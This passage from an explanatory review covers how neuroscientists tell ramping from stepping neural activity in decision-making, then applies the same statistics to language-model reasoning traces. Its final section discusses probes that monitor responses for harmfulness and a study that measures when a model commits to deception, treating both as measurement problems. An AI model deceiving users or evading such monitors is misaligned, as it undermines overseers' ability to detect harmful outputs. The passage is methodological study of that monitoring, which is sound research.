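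The rebuttal also addressed the monkeys' behaviour. Much of the confidence that LIP neurons accumulate evidence comes from how well accumulation explains choices and reaction times. Latimer and colleagues showed that a model without accumulation could reproduce some core features of the behaviour that others had offered as evidence for it. Accumulation may still be right, but researchers can't infer it from a monkey's accuracy and timing alone and then treat a ramping average as neural evidence of it. The critics had themselves suggested that this monkey might have been waiting for conspicuous moments in the motion.

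### More flexible models

By this point both sides had changed one assumption at a time. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) extended both models.

Zoltowski and colleagues first allowed non-Poisson spiking in both models. Real neurons depart from the Poisson assumption because they can't fire again immediately after a spike and some tend to fire in bursts. Under a Poisson model, a burst must be either a coincidence or a brief rise in the underlying rate, which could in principle bias the comparison between the two accounts of the rate. With non-Poisson spiking allowed, more neurons were still better described by the stepping model, whether the models were conditioned on the strength of the motion or on the monkey's choice. The stepping model's lead in 2015 was evidently not just a product of the Poisson assumption.

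Then they changed how the ramping model turns its hidden quantity into a firing rate. They added a baseline above zero and a *compressive nonlinearity*, which means that equal increases in the hidden quantity raise the rate by less and less. For example, if the rate above baseline grew with the square root of the hidden quantity, the neuron would complete half of its rise during the first quarter of the climb. Because the rate rises quickly and then flattens, a straight ramp fits such a neuron badly, and a jump may fit it better even though the hidden quantity never jumps.

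With both changes, the ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. Zoltowski and colleagues found the same in additional data sets, with each model accounting for a substantial fraction of the neurons.

The fits don't really support the conclusion that LIP contains two kinds of neuron. The improved ramping model often needed so much noise that its hidden path could cross most of its range within a few moments. Some of the neurons it fit better may therefore have changed almost as abruptly as those the stepping model fit better. An even split could come from two distinct groups, or from a single group of neurons that lie between the two models and are assigned to one or the other because of small differences in fit.

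### Why the details mattered so much

Spikes contain very little information about whether a neuron's firing rate ramps or jumps. The neuron from the earlier example, which climbs from 20 to 40 spikes per second in 250 milliseconds, fires an average of 3.1 spikes in the first half of the climb and 4.4 in the second. A neuron that jumps halfway through that period fires an average of 2.5 and 5.0. The difference is about half a spike in each half, far less than the random variation from trial to trial. Even if we knew exactly when the climb took place, the log likelihood of a correct ramping model would be only about 0.15 units per trial higher than that of a jump model.

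Errors elsewhere in the trial can affect the comparison far more. In the earlier example of a ramping model without a floor, five late spikes on a single trial put the model 18 units behind, and it would take about 120 trials of evidence from the climb to make that up. So the comparison can depend on what the neuron does after the decision, even though both sides accept that LIP neurons can hold a steady high or low rate once the monkey has decided. The DIC difference can then be large and consistent for reasons unrelated to how the neuron reached that rate.

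Better assumptions help with this problem in a way that more data won't. But a researcher has to think of those assumptions first, as with the baseline, whose omission became obvious only after someone had pointed it out.

One way around this is to let the data determine the form of the model. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, tried this with neurons from another area, the dorsal premotor cortex, which is further forward in the brain. Two monkeys looked at a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched one of two targets to report which colour was more common. The model has a hidden decision variable x that changes according to

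rate of change of x = −D × dΦ/dx + √(2D) × ξ

ξ is random noise and D sets its strength. Φ is a *potential*, which works like a landscape. The variable x tends to roll downhill while the noise pushes it about, and the trial ends when x reaches a boundary on either side. A separate function f(x) converts x into the neuron's firing rate. The ramping model of 2015 resembles the special case in which the landscape is a straight slope and the firing rate is proportional to x. Genkin and colleagues estimated the shapes of Φ and f from the spikes instead of fixing them in advance.

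Separating the two functions matters for the dispute over LIP. If f is steep in the middle and flat at either end, a gradual change in x produces a rather sudden change in firing, so a neuron can appear to switch while the quantity it follows ramps. The stepping and ramping models could not represent this because each combined a claim about the hidden process with a claim about how firing relates to it.

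They fitted each neuron separately and obtained usable fits for 184 out of 216. The landscapes were very similar across neurons, with a nearly straight slope down to the boundary on the side of the correct choice and a single barrier before the boundary on the side of the wrong choice. Easier checkerboards had a steeper slope and a higher barrier. According to this model, x moves smoothly toward a correct answer, but reaches a wrong one only if the noise carries it across the barrier. Crossing the barrier should look more like a switch, so the same neuron could be closer to a ramp on correct trials and closer to a switch on errors, which neither of the 2015 models allows for.

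These neurons come from a different area and a different task, so they can't settle what the LIP neurons were doing. The model also assumes that spikes are Poisson and that x moves continuously, which means it can only approximate an instantaneous jump. But it predicted the spikes of most neurons better than their trial averages did, which is direct evidence that single trials departed from the average.

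The exchange considerably weakened the original claim about LIP. There is no longer much reason to think that three-quarters of these neurons switch, because that figure depended on a ramping model that couldn't level off above zero. The older view that they all ramp isn't secure either. The stepping model still fit a substantial share of neurons better after its critics had improved the ramping model, and the averaged curves that first made ramping seem obvious are compatible with both. Neither group has shown that the neurons better fit by stepping differ in kind from those better fit by ramping.

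Latimer and colleagues had said from the start that researchers would need to record many neurons at once to tell whether a population ramps or switches on a single trial. Zylberberg and Shadlen considered the narrower question of whether single neurons represent graded quantities. They thought experiments were the best way to answer it, though they expected statistical analyses like these to contribute.

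## Recordings of many neurons during one decision

The dispute over LIP depended on how to interpret one neuron's spikes on a single trial. Recording many neurons at once makes this easier because the experimenter can average over neurons within a trial instead of over trials. Twenty neurons that each fire at 30 spikes per second together produce an average of 30 spikes in 50 milliseconds, and 60 if their rates double. If the spikes are independent, the first total has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the doubling is obvious on a single trial.

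Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare recording one neuron at a time to watching one bird in a migrating flock. Someone who watches that bird turn, even many times, may not learn how the flock turns.

### Averaging over neurons instead of trials

Averaging over neurons can hide sudden switches, just as averaging over trials can. If each neuron jumps at a different time within a trial, the population average can ramp on that trial even though every neuron switches suddenly. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, a modelling study, describes this combination of stepping neurons and a ramping population.

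Variation between trials can help show whether neurons jump independently or together. Suppose 20 neurons each jump from 20 to 40 spikes per second, at independent moments spread evenly over 400 milliseconds. Halfway through, the mean rate of the group is 30, and it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2.2. With 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation is only 0.3, so the population ramps almost identically on every trial. If the neurons all jump together, at a moment that varies between trials, the standard deviation is 10 however many neurons there are.

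In an intermediate case, each neuron might jump when a shared running total passes that neuron's own threshold. The population's activity would then closely follow the total, including its fluctuations, even though each neuron had only two levels.

| What the neurons do | One neuron on one trial | The population on one trial |
|---|---|---|
| All follow a shared running total | gradual | gradual, different on each trial |
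| All switch together | sudden | sudden |
| Switch independently | sudden | gradual, nearly the same on each trial |
| Switch at different levels of a shared total | sudden | gradual, different on each trial |

A large recording can therefore rule out the second and third rows without separating the first from the fourth.

In 2012, three years before the dispute began, Bollimunta, Totten and Ditterich analysed small groups of LIP neurons recorded together. They concluded that the neurons typically changed their firing rates gradually during individual decisions. They also found trials that looked like changes of mind, in which the group was briefly in the state associated with one answer and then moved to the state associated with the other. But averaging over a handful of neurons doesn't remove much noise. With five neurons firing at 30 spikes per second, an estimate of their mean rate from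 a 50-millisecond window is typically off by about 11 spikes per second.

### A thousand neurons in LIP

Steinemann and colleagues recorded many more neurons at once with Neuropixels probes, thin shanks that can record from 384 electrical contacts simultaneously. Two monkeys completed 17,826 trials of the reaction-time version of the moving-dots task in eight sessions. The probes recorded 1,084 LIP neurons in total, between 54 and 203 per session.

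To get one trace per trial, Steinemann and colleagues multiplied each neuron's spikes by a fixed weight and added up the results. They chose the weights in several ways. One method found the weights that came closest to producing a straight line on every trial that ended with a look at the target on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. The line ran from −1, at 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, to 1, at 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. Another method was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variance in the neurons' average responses. The third averaged the neurons whose response fields covered that same target. They identified 152 of these neurons, 9 to 34 per session, from a separate task in which the monkey looked at single targets after a delay.

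Fitting the weights to a ramp could make sudden changes look gradual if the jumps come at different stages of the decision, because the fit might produce weights that make those jumps add up to a ramp. It couldn't smooth out a jump that all the neurons make together, since any fixed weighted sum of their activity would jump too. The simple average has no weights to fit, and its traces looked much like the others, but it would also turn staggered jumps into a ramp.

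On single trials the signal wandered up and down, unlike the smooth average, and trials with the same motion diverged. Steinemann and colleagues checked whether this wandering matched *drift-diffusion*, a steady drift with random noise added at every moment. They used 5,927 trials with 0% or 3.2% coherence and measured the signal in six windows over the first 300 milliseconds of the presumed accumulation.

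The variance across trials grew with time, though more slowly towards the end than in unlimited diffusion. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the bound that stops the process and to firing rates being unable to fall below zero, and simulations with these limits supported that explanation. The correlations between windows also followed the predicted pattern closely, once the prediction allowed for the smoothing of the signal. This comparison had one free parameter, the factor that scaled down the measured variance to remove spike noise. They chose the value that brought the correlations closest to the theory, which makes the match somewhat less impressive.

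These two tests can't rule out a population that switches once per trial, up or down, because switches at scattered times can produce the same variance and correlations as gradual build-up. How the activity relates to behaviour is more informative.

### What the signal predicts about behaviour

For this analysis, Steinemann and colleagues kept only hard trials (6.4% coherence or less) with reaction times of at least 670 milliseconds. Among trials with the same motion, the monkey was more likely to choose the target on the opposite side when the signal was higher, and a higher signal also went with a shorter reaction time for those choices. Both relations were present from about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared and grew stronger over the next 300 milliseconds.

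They also tested whether a later value of the signal makes an earlier one redundant. A running total at 550 milliseconds already includes everything it contained at 400, so once the later value is known, the earlier one should add nothing to the prediction of behaviour. In the recordings, including the later value greatly weakened the earlier one's relation to behaviour, and the reduction was significant in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of the relation remained, but about as much remained in simulations of an accumulator observed through a similar number of noisy neurons.

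A population that switched once and stayed at its new level would also pass some of these tests. More of its trials would have switched by 550 milliseconds than by 400, so the later value would predict the choice better and make the earlier one redundant. The timing is harder to explain with a single switch, because the monkey could answer whenever it was ready. These trials all lasted at least 670 milliseconds, yet the signal already leaned towards the eventual choice hundreds of milliseconds earlier. If one switch at 300 milliseconds decided the choice, it is unclear why the monkey would wait so long to respond. Several smaller switches would fit the timing better, but many small switches are hard to distinguish from gradual change.

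Steinemann and colleagues don't report fitting a stepping model to the signal, so nobody has tested these data with the direct comparison that was at the centre of the single-neuron dispute. Their evidence for gradual change concerns the population. They also argue that the neurons covering the target directly represent the accumulated evidence. But they base this on the average of 9 to 34 such neurons, which could change gradually even if each neuron switched suddenly at its own threshold.

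Pooling also has limits here because the firing of these 152 neurons was correlated, though weakly, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs. If that correlation were all noise, averaging any number of such neurons would reduce noise no more than averaging about 15 independent ones. Some of the correlation probably comes from the decision signal, which the neurons would share and which also varies from trial to trial.

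### What the reviewers questioned

eLife published the reviews and replies alongside the article by Steinemann and colleagues. One reviewer thought the recordings settled the debate "rather compellingly". Another objected that the first version reduced the activity of so many neurons to a single number at each moment, although activity in LIP varies along more than one dimension. The similarity of the signals also seemed circular to this reviewer, because the ramp weights came from a pattern already known from the target neurons.

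Steinemann and colleagues replied that they were looking for the decision signal and never claimed it was the only signal in LIP. By one standard measure, the activity had about 4.4 dimensions. They also pointed out that they had chosen the target neurons, only 14.5% of those recorded, without using the moving-dots task. This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, at least for the simple average.

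The same reviewer asked for controls. When Steinemann and colleagues shuffled the weights among neurons, the signal's relation to behaviour almost disappeared, and it vanished when they paired each trial's signal with the behaviour from another trial. The reviewers also asked them to tone down causal language, because the experiment recorded activity without altering it.

Steinemann and colleagues had also suggested that a small group of LIP neurons that respond to the direction of the dots supply the evidence that the target neurons add up. The reviewer objected, asking for more neurons and a test of whether their activity, summed over time, predicted behaviour. The sum predicted the choice increasingly well but barely predicted reaction time. Steinemann and colleagues left both results out of the article because reporting only the favourable one would have been cherry-picking, and they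 presented the idea as a question for future experiments.

In theory, the signal should reach the same level just before the eye movement, whatever the strength of the motion. In four of the eight sessions, the ramp-based signal differed with motion strength at that point, but this mismatch came up only briefly. In the published reviews, no reviewer asks for a comparison with a stepping model.

### Two areas with similar averages

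A companion study, *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, compared LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements and receives input from LIP. Average activity in both areas depends on the strength and direction of the motion and predicts the choice, and researchers had taken this similarity as a sign that the areas share one representation of the decision. The clearest difference in the averages is a large burst in the colliculus that begins about 150 milliseconds before the eyes move.

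On single trials, the LIP signal wanders as drift-diffusion would, while activity in the colliculus comes in bursts. According to Steinemann and colleagues, the last burst ends the decision. The bursts come at different times on different trials, so their average is a ramp much like the one in LIP, even though the underlying process is gradual in LIP and sudden in the colliculus.

### Shared dynamics in premotor cortex

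Genkin and colleagues tested whether neurons in a population follow the same path on each trial. Their model of premotor cortex, in which a hidden variable moves over a landscape towards one of two boundaries, had fitted most neurons well individually. But each neuron could still have been following its own copy of the variable, with some copies moving towards one answer and others towards the opposite one. The researchers therefore fitted the model again to neurons recorded together, requiring them all to share a single path.

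If the neurons changed independently, making them share one model should have worsened the fit. In one monkey, the shared model did much better than separate models, by a median of 190 units of log likelihood. In the other, there was no clear difference.

A stricter test predicted each neuron's spikes from the path inferred from all the other neurons. For the first monkey, this prediction was better than the neuron's own trial average, sorted by choice and difficulty, by a median of 49 units. For the second, the advantage was 6.5 units and could have been due to chance. Neurons that switched independently would not improve predictions of each other's spikes, so the result is strong evidence against independent switching in the first monkey and weaker evidence in the second. But the predictions would also improve if all the neurons switched together.

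The shared path also predicted the monkeys' choices, although the fitting did not use them. Its accuracy was 90% and 73%, compared with 69% and 59% for paths inferred from single neurons.

Genkin and colleagues think their results may explain why the LIP comparisons split evenly. In premotor cortex, the relation between the hidden variable and the firing rate varied greatly between neurons, which the LIP models didn't allow for. Neurons that share a single gradual process could therefore appear to follow different processes.

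### Sudden commitment in rats

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for a gradual process that ends suddenly. Rats heard two streams of randomly timed clicks, one from the left and one from the right, and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The streams lasted between 0.2 and 1 second, and the rats had to keep still until the sounds ended, so a rat could decide long before it moved. Neuropixels probes recorded hundreds of neurons at a time from six areas in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain.

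Luo and colleagues first used a neural network to estimate how the population's state z changes from moment to moment:

rate of change of z = F(z, u) + noise

Here u is the input, which is a left click, a right click or silence. F(z, 0) gives the change in z without a click, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) gives the extra change that a click causes. Two dimensions were enough to describe z. Early in a trial, clicks caused most of the change in z. Later, z changed mainly by itself, and in a different direction. The gaps between clicks made it possible to distinguish these two influences, which is much harder with continuously moving dots.

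The researchers suspected that the turn marked the moment when the rat committed to an answer. To find this moment on each trial, they built a simpler model. In it, a running total of the clicks drifts and wanders until it reaches an upper or lower bound, then stays there. Each neuron has one weight that relates its firing to the total before a bound is reached, and another for afterwards. All the neurons change weights at the same moment.

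The same decision can produce both ramping and stepping neurons if some neurons' weights change at commitment. Suppose the total climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A neuron with a weight of 20 both before and after commitment ramps up by 20 spikes per second and then levels off. A neuron with a weight of 2 before and 20 after gains only 2 spikes per second during the climb, then suddenly gains 18 more, which looks like a step. In the recordings, neurons ranged from one type to the other, and some ramped up during accumulation and declined after commitment.

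### Testing the moment of commitment

If the inferred moment is a real commitment, later clicks shouldn't affect the choice. Luo and colleagues checked this on 9,397 trials where the moment fell at least 0.2 seconds from either end of the sound. Clicks influenced which way the rat turned until that moment, when their influence dropped abruptly to zero. When they aligned the trials on the start of the sound instead, the influence of the clicks changed smoothly, as it had in earlier studies. Averaging over switches that happen at different times can therefore make abrupt changes look gradual in behaviour as well as in firing rates.

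This test matters because the model assumes a sudden change, so the sudden changes in firing around the inferred moment are weak evidence by themselves. The model also depends on behaviour, because Luo and colleagues fitted its parameters to the rats' choices and used the click times to locate each commitment. This might exaggerate the influence of clicks just before commitment, because the total is more likely to reach a bound after clicks that favour that side. It is less likely to remove the influence of later clicks if the rats were still using them.

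The method found a commitment on only 34.7% of trials. Rats were less accurate on the others, as the model predicts if noise countered the evidence on those trials. On some trials, the commitment came more than a second before the rat moved, so it wasn't just the start of the movement.

Genkin and colleagues explain this kind of turn differently. In earlier studies, the pattern of firing that best predicted a choice often seemed to change during a trial. They argue that this can happen without a separate event if the population follows a single path that curves because each neuron's firing depends on the hidden variable in its own nonlinear way. But Luo and colleagues found that individual trials strayed from the average path and spread over two dimensions, which is hard to explain with a single curved path. The two groups studied different animals, areas and tasks, so both could be right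 about their own recordings.

The rat results suggest how the gradual and sudden accounts of LIP might be reconciled. The monkey whose recordings started the dispute had probably often decided while the dots were still moving. If monkeys commit as the rats seem to, the activity of LIP neurons with small weights before commitment would have looked like a step, and that of the others like a ramp. However, Luo and colleagues recorded no areas in the parietal cortex, so this explanation is still a guess. Researchers could test it by recording many LIP neurons while a monkey watches the dots and then waits, estimating the moment of commitment from some of the neurons, and checking whether the others change at that moment. They would also need to check whether motion after that moment still affects the choice.

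## Measuring when a single language-model response changes

Language models have no spike noise, so a researcher can look for a switch in a single response without averaging over many. But each of the three common methods of measuring the change can make a sudden change look gradual or a gradual one look sudden, even without averaging.

The first measure is the score a probe gives after every token. The second is a forced answer, the answer the model gives when its reasoning is cut off and it must respond immediately. The third is the *resampled outcome probability*, the share of new continuations from a fixed partial response that end in a given outcome.

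Forcing an answer shows what the model would say now, while resampling shows what final answers it would reach if left to continue. A probe trained on final outcomes estimates much the same thing as resampling, but from activations. The methods can therefore disagree even without measurement error, as in these imagined responses.

| Response | Forced answer | Resampled probability of the final answer |
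|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication that the model nearly always gets right | wrong until the last sentences, then right | close to 1 throughout |
| A fact the model knows | right from the start | close to 1 throughout |
| A random pick between two names at sentence 20 | evenly split, then the chosen name | 0.5, then 1 |
| A wrong first guess that the model nearly always corrects at sentence 30 | wrong until sentence 30, then right | close to 1 throughout |

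### Probe scores

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final response would be harmful or the answer to a maths problem would be wrong. When a probe used one token at a time, its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, so its trace was full of apparent switches. This kind of probe also predicted harmful responses poorly. It scored 72.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while probes that pooled all the tokens so far scored above 91.

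Boppana and colleagues also found that single-token probes failed, and they suggest that one token is unlikely to hold the final answer at every point in a long response. Most probe traces are therefore pooled across tokens, and their shape depends on the kind of pooling.

The simplest kind is a running mean. If the activations switch permanently to a new level at token 200, the running mean is only 20% of the way to that level at token 250, halfway at token 400 and 80% of the way at token 1,000. This makes a sudden switch look like a gradual change that slows down, and the change looks slower when the switch happens later in the response.

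Boppana and colleagues used *attention pooling*, a weighted mean in which the probe learns which tokens should count most. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its relevance score, so a token that scores 5 above the rest counts as much as 148 ordinary tokens. If it is the 200th token, it immediately gets 43% of the total weight, and the probe's output can jump. By token 1,000, its share has fallen to 13%. One distinctive phrase can therefore make the probe's output rise suddenly and then fade slowly, even if the other activations never change.

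Chrabąszcz and colleagues preferred a running maximum. Their probe turns each token's activations into feature values, keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far, and converts these maxima into a probability. The maxima never fall, but the probability can, because some features count against the outcome. A feature's later drop doesn't change the probability, so a one-token spike has the same effect as a lasting rise to the same level.

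A running maximum can also make noise look like a switch. If a feature fluctuates at random around a fixed level, it reaches a new maximum about three times in its first ten tokens, counting the first token, but only two or three times between tokens 101 and 1,000. Its running maximum therefore has long flat stretches and occasional jumps that become rarer, which could easily be mistaken for a model settling on an answer. With many features, the jumps blend into a smoother curve. The method is reasonable for monitoring, where stable scores are useful, but poorly suited to finding when something changed. Pooling only the last 50 tokens would be better for that, since old activations would drop out.

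The S-shaped function that turns a probe's log odds into a probability can make a steady rise look sudden, and it can also hide a real switch. A jump in log odds from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, but a jump of the same size from 4 to 8 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.9997. Plotting the log odds as well avoids this problem.

How fast a change appears depends on the scale of the log odds, so it helps to check a probe's *calibration*, meaning whether answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The best probes in Boppana and colleagues' work were well calibrated, so the steepness of the changes they showed wasn't arbitrary.

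### Forced answers

To get a forced answer, Boppana and colleagues cut off the reasoning, add a prompt asking for the final choice, and read the probabilities of the four option letters, which they rescale to add up to 1. If the model gives 1.5% to A, 0.5% to B and 98% to words that would continue the reasoning, rescaling gives A 75% and B 25%. This looks like a clear preference for A, although the model gave the option letters a total probability of only 2%.

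The interruption also puts the model in a situation it wouldn't normally produce itself. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why forced answers compared less well with probes in smaller models. If a model handles interruptions badly, its forced answers will make the change seem later than it was.

A change can also seem to happen too early if the model keeps reasoning after it is interrupted. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons between answers with and without reasoning, and found that 16 did nothing to stop models from reasoning in the answers meant to be without it. Telling 29 open-weight models not to show their working didn't reliably stop them, and about a third of their answers were still long. To prevent this, the researchers began the answer for the model and cut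 it short after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 16.0 points from reasoning over these forced answers, but only 2.7 points over answers it was only asked to give without reasoning. The researchers tested answers given before any reasoning, but if a model is interrupted at sentence 10 and asked for its answer, that answer could also partly reflect reasoning done after that point.

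The shape of a trace also depends on whether it records the model's top answer or that answer's probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the answers models gave when forced to respond without reasoning with those they usually reached when free to reason. The two matched on 67% of test questions, and reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the leading candidate. A trace of the top answer could stay flat while that answer's probability rose, and it can jump even when the probabilities change gradually.

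Researchers usually force an answer only at the end of a sentence or paragraph, so any change within that stretch will look sudden.

### Resampled outcomes

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one response is not enough to understand a model's reasoning, because the model could have written many others. Resampling produces continuations that the model would write itself, so it avoids the artificial situation created by forcing an answer. In their decision-making tasks, hand-made edits to the reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

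Let V be the true probability that a continuation from a given point ends in the outcome. With n continuations, the estimate has a standard error of

√(V(1 − V)/n)

The standard error of V is largest when V is 0.5, where it is 0.07 for 50 continuations and 0.16 for 10. The difference in V between two neighbouring sentences has a larger standard error, 0.10 for 50 continuations and 0.22 for 10.

These errors can create false switches. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception, uses 50 continuations per sentence and counts a change of more than 0.3 between neighbouring sentences as a commitment. If V stays at 0.5, chance alone produces such a change at about 0.2% of sentence boundaries. With 10 continuations, the rate would be about 12%, or four to five false switches in a response of 40 sentences.

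V is an average over possible continuations, so even a perfect estimate of it doesn't describe an internal state. Suppose a model doing a calculation has a 1% chance at each of 150 tokens of making a mistake it can't recover from. V for the correct answer starts at 0.22 and, in a response without mistakes, rises smoothly to 0.47 halfway through and 1 at the end. It rises because the model has fewer chances left to make a mistake, and this can happen without the model gradually becoming more inclined towards the answer.

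### Selecting responses by their outcome

Researchers often average V over the responses that ended in a particular outcome, such as deception. The resulting curve can't fall and must end at 1, whatever the individual traces look like.

To see why, first consider the average over all responses. Suppose V is 0.5, and the next sentence will take it to 0.7 with probability 0.6 or to 0.2 with probability 0.4. The average afterwards is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before. The same holds at every sentence, because V already accounts for everything the model might write next. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. Averaged over all responses, V therefore stays at its starting value, V₀.

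Now keep only the responses that end in the outcome. A response that has reached a given value of V goes on to end in the outcome with exactly that probability, so responses at 0.8 are four times as likely to be kept as responses at 0.2. Weighting each response by V/V₀ gives

mean of V among the selected responses = E[V²]/V₀ = V₀ + Var(V)/V₀

E and Var are the mean and variance over all responses, not just the selected ones. The variance can't fall, because the changes in V are uncorrelated and each one adds to it. At the end, every V is either 0 or 1, so V² equals V and the mean over the selected responses is V₀/V₀ = 1.

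Suppose 1,000 responses each start with a 20% chance of deception. In each response, that chance stays at 20% until a randomly chosen sentence between 1 and 40, then jumps to 100% with probability 0.2 or drops to 0% with probability 0.8.

| Sentence | Already at 1 | Already at 0 | Still at 0.2 | Mean of all 1,000 | Mean of the 200 that end in deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
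| 10 | 50 | 200 | 750 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 150 | 600 | 250 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The last column looks like a steady build-up to deception, although every response switches once. The column would be identical if V instead wandered in many small changes and its variance grew at the same rate, so we can't tell from its rise whether individual responses change gradually. The column does show when the outcomes are settled on average. If every response switched at sentence 20, the values would jump there.

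Economists already knew versions of this result. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, showed that new evidence can't lower the expected probability of whatever is true. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, imagine an uninformed observer, Alice, and another, Carroll, who already knows the answer, as does a researcher who has sorted responses by outcome. Carroll expects Alice's probability to rise, while Alice expects no change on average. The weight V/V₀ is the ratio that connects their two expectations. A companion paper, *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), shows that the expected probability keeps rising as more observations arrive.

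The same thing happens when a researcher tracks each response's final answer. With four equally likely options, the mean of V for that answer starts at 0.25 and must rise to 1.

For a perfectly calibrated probe, the selected mean is again the mean square of the score divided by V₀. This mean could fall if the probe became less informative during the response, but any calibrated score that varies across responses will be higher, on average, in those that end in the outcome. Chrabąszcz and colleagues plotted average probe scores for safe and harmful responses, and the curves began to separate as the reasoning started. Their probes weren't perfectly calibrated, but a useful predictor should produce some separation like this whether individual responses switch suddenly or ramp up gradually.

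The result for V requires the same model, with the same sampling settings, to write both the original responses and the continuations. Positions must be counted from the start, and responses that have ended must stay in the average at their final value of 0 or 1. Rescaling positions by response length can change the mean of V. Suppose V starts at 0.5 for every response. Half of the responses reach the outcome at sentence 10 and stop there, while the rest drop to 0 at that sentence and continue to sentence 40. At half their length, the first group is at sentence 5 with V at 0.5, and the second is at sentence 20 with V at 0, so the mean has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

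This makes the average of V over all responses a useful check. If it drifts by more than sampling error can explain when the conditions should hold, something is wrong with the procedure. Forced answers don't have to satisfy this rule, so an average drift in them can be a real finding about the model. *Martingale Score* (2025) tested how models' beliefs change as they reason, and found that the changes were predictable from the initial belief. The models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

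### Forking paths

Single traces of V avoid the selection problem but take a lot of computation. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for producing them token by token. They had GPT-3.5 write a base response, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they generated 30 continuations from that token and from every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, then weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities. This estimated the probability of each final answer at every position, and used about a million tokens per response.

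In one response to a question about an actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34. The model then wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. In other responses, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

To find such places automatically, they reduced the probabilities at each position to one number, their distance from the starting probabilities. A statistical model then fitted straight segments to these distances and estimated where the breaks between segments, or *changepoints*, fell. It found at least one changepoint in 63% of responses on a task about the last letters of names, 43% on a set of exam questions, and none on a simple task about coin flips.

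These percentages only approximate the share of responses that switch. A changepoint can be a change of slope as well as a jump, so a ramp that begins halfway through a response also counts. The distance measure can also miss switches. If a model starts with equal probability on three answers, then puts all of it on the first and later moves it all to the second, the trace stays flat through the second change because both distributions are equally far from the starting one.

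The base response isn't a random sample either, so V can drift over the course of it. In the earlier example, the next sentence takes V to 0.7 with probability 0.6 and to 0.2 with probability 0.4, so choosing the more likely option raises V every time.

The method also estimated the chance of completing a response without sampling a token that would greatly change the likely outcome. This chance averaged only 20% for the coin-flip task, even though its traces had no changepoints. Small chances of sampling such a token can add up over a response, yet a response that happens to avoid them all may show no changepoint.

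Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, examined how much of the movement in these traces is real rather than sampling error. They used two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 multiple-choice questions, and generated 200 continuations for every token considered at each position, or up to 1,000 for two questions. As the number of continuations grew, most of the jaggedness disappeared, and its size fell almost exactly as sampling error should. The traces then showed long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp changes.

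The method recovers this pattern from fewer continuations by pooling those from neighbouring positions. Ten continuations per sentence are too few to reliably detect a jump of 0.3 at a single sentence. But if V is flat for ten sentences on either side of the jump, each side has 100 continuations, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 0.07. The program first looks for changepoints, then smooths the estimates only between them. It chooses its settings by testing predictions on held-out continuations. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, the method was about as accurate as using 3.3 times as many without smoothing.

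The method needs both smoothing and changepoints to tell switches from ramps. Smoothing without changepoints kept at least 93% of the overall improvement but blurred the sharp changes. In one example, it put 27% of the probability on the wrong answers, compared with 1% for the full method. Using changepoints with flat segments between them turned slow drifts into a series of steps. A low overall error is poor evidence that a method gets the switches right, because most positions are far from any switch.

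Spacing the measurements too widely also hides changes. Measuring every 16 tokens made the error around sharp changes more than twice as large as measuring every 4. At the largest changes, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. The questions were all multiple choice and the responses were fairly short, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or longer reasoning.

### Models of hidden states

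A different approach is to look for switches in the activations themselves, without choosing an outcome first. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer activations after each sentence in about 9,800 responses from eight models. They reduced the thousands of numbers per sentence to 40, which kept about half of the variation. They then fitted a *switching linear dynamical system*:

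next activations = current activations + change predicted by the current regime + noise

A *regime* is a hidden state with its own linear rule for how the activations change and its own amount of noise. Between sentences, the system can move to another regime with a fixed probability. With four regimes, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next sentence's activations on new responses, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. When both models used the 40 dimensions and differed only in the number of regimes, four regimes explained 74% and one explained 58%.

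This is good evidence that one linear rule isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the activations jump. A regime is a rule for how the activations move, so the rule can change while the activations continue smoothly. Several linear rules can also approximate a single smooth curve. To get cleaner data, Carson and Reisizadeh left out changes below a minimum size, which removes some of the small movements that would make up a ramp.

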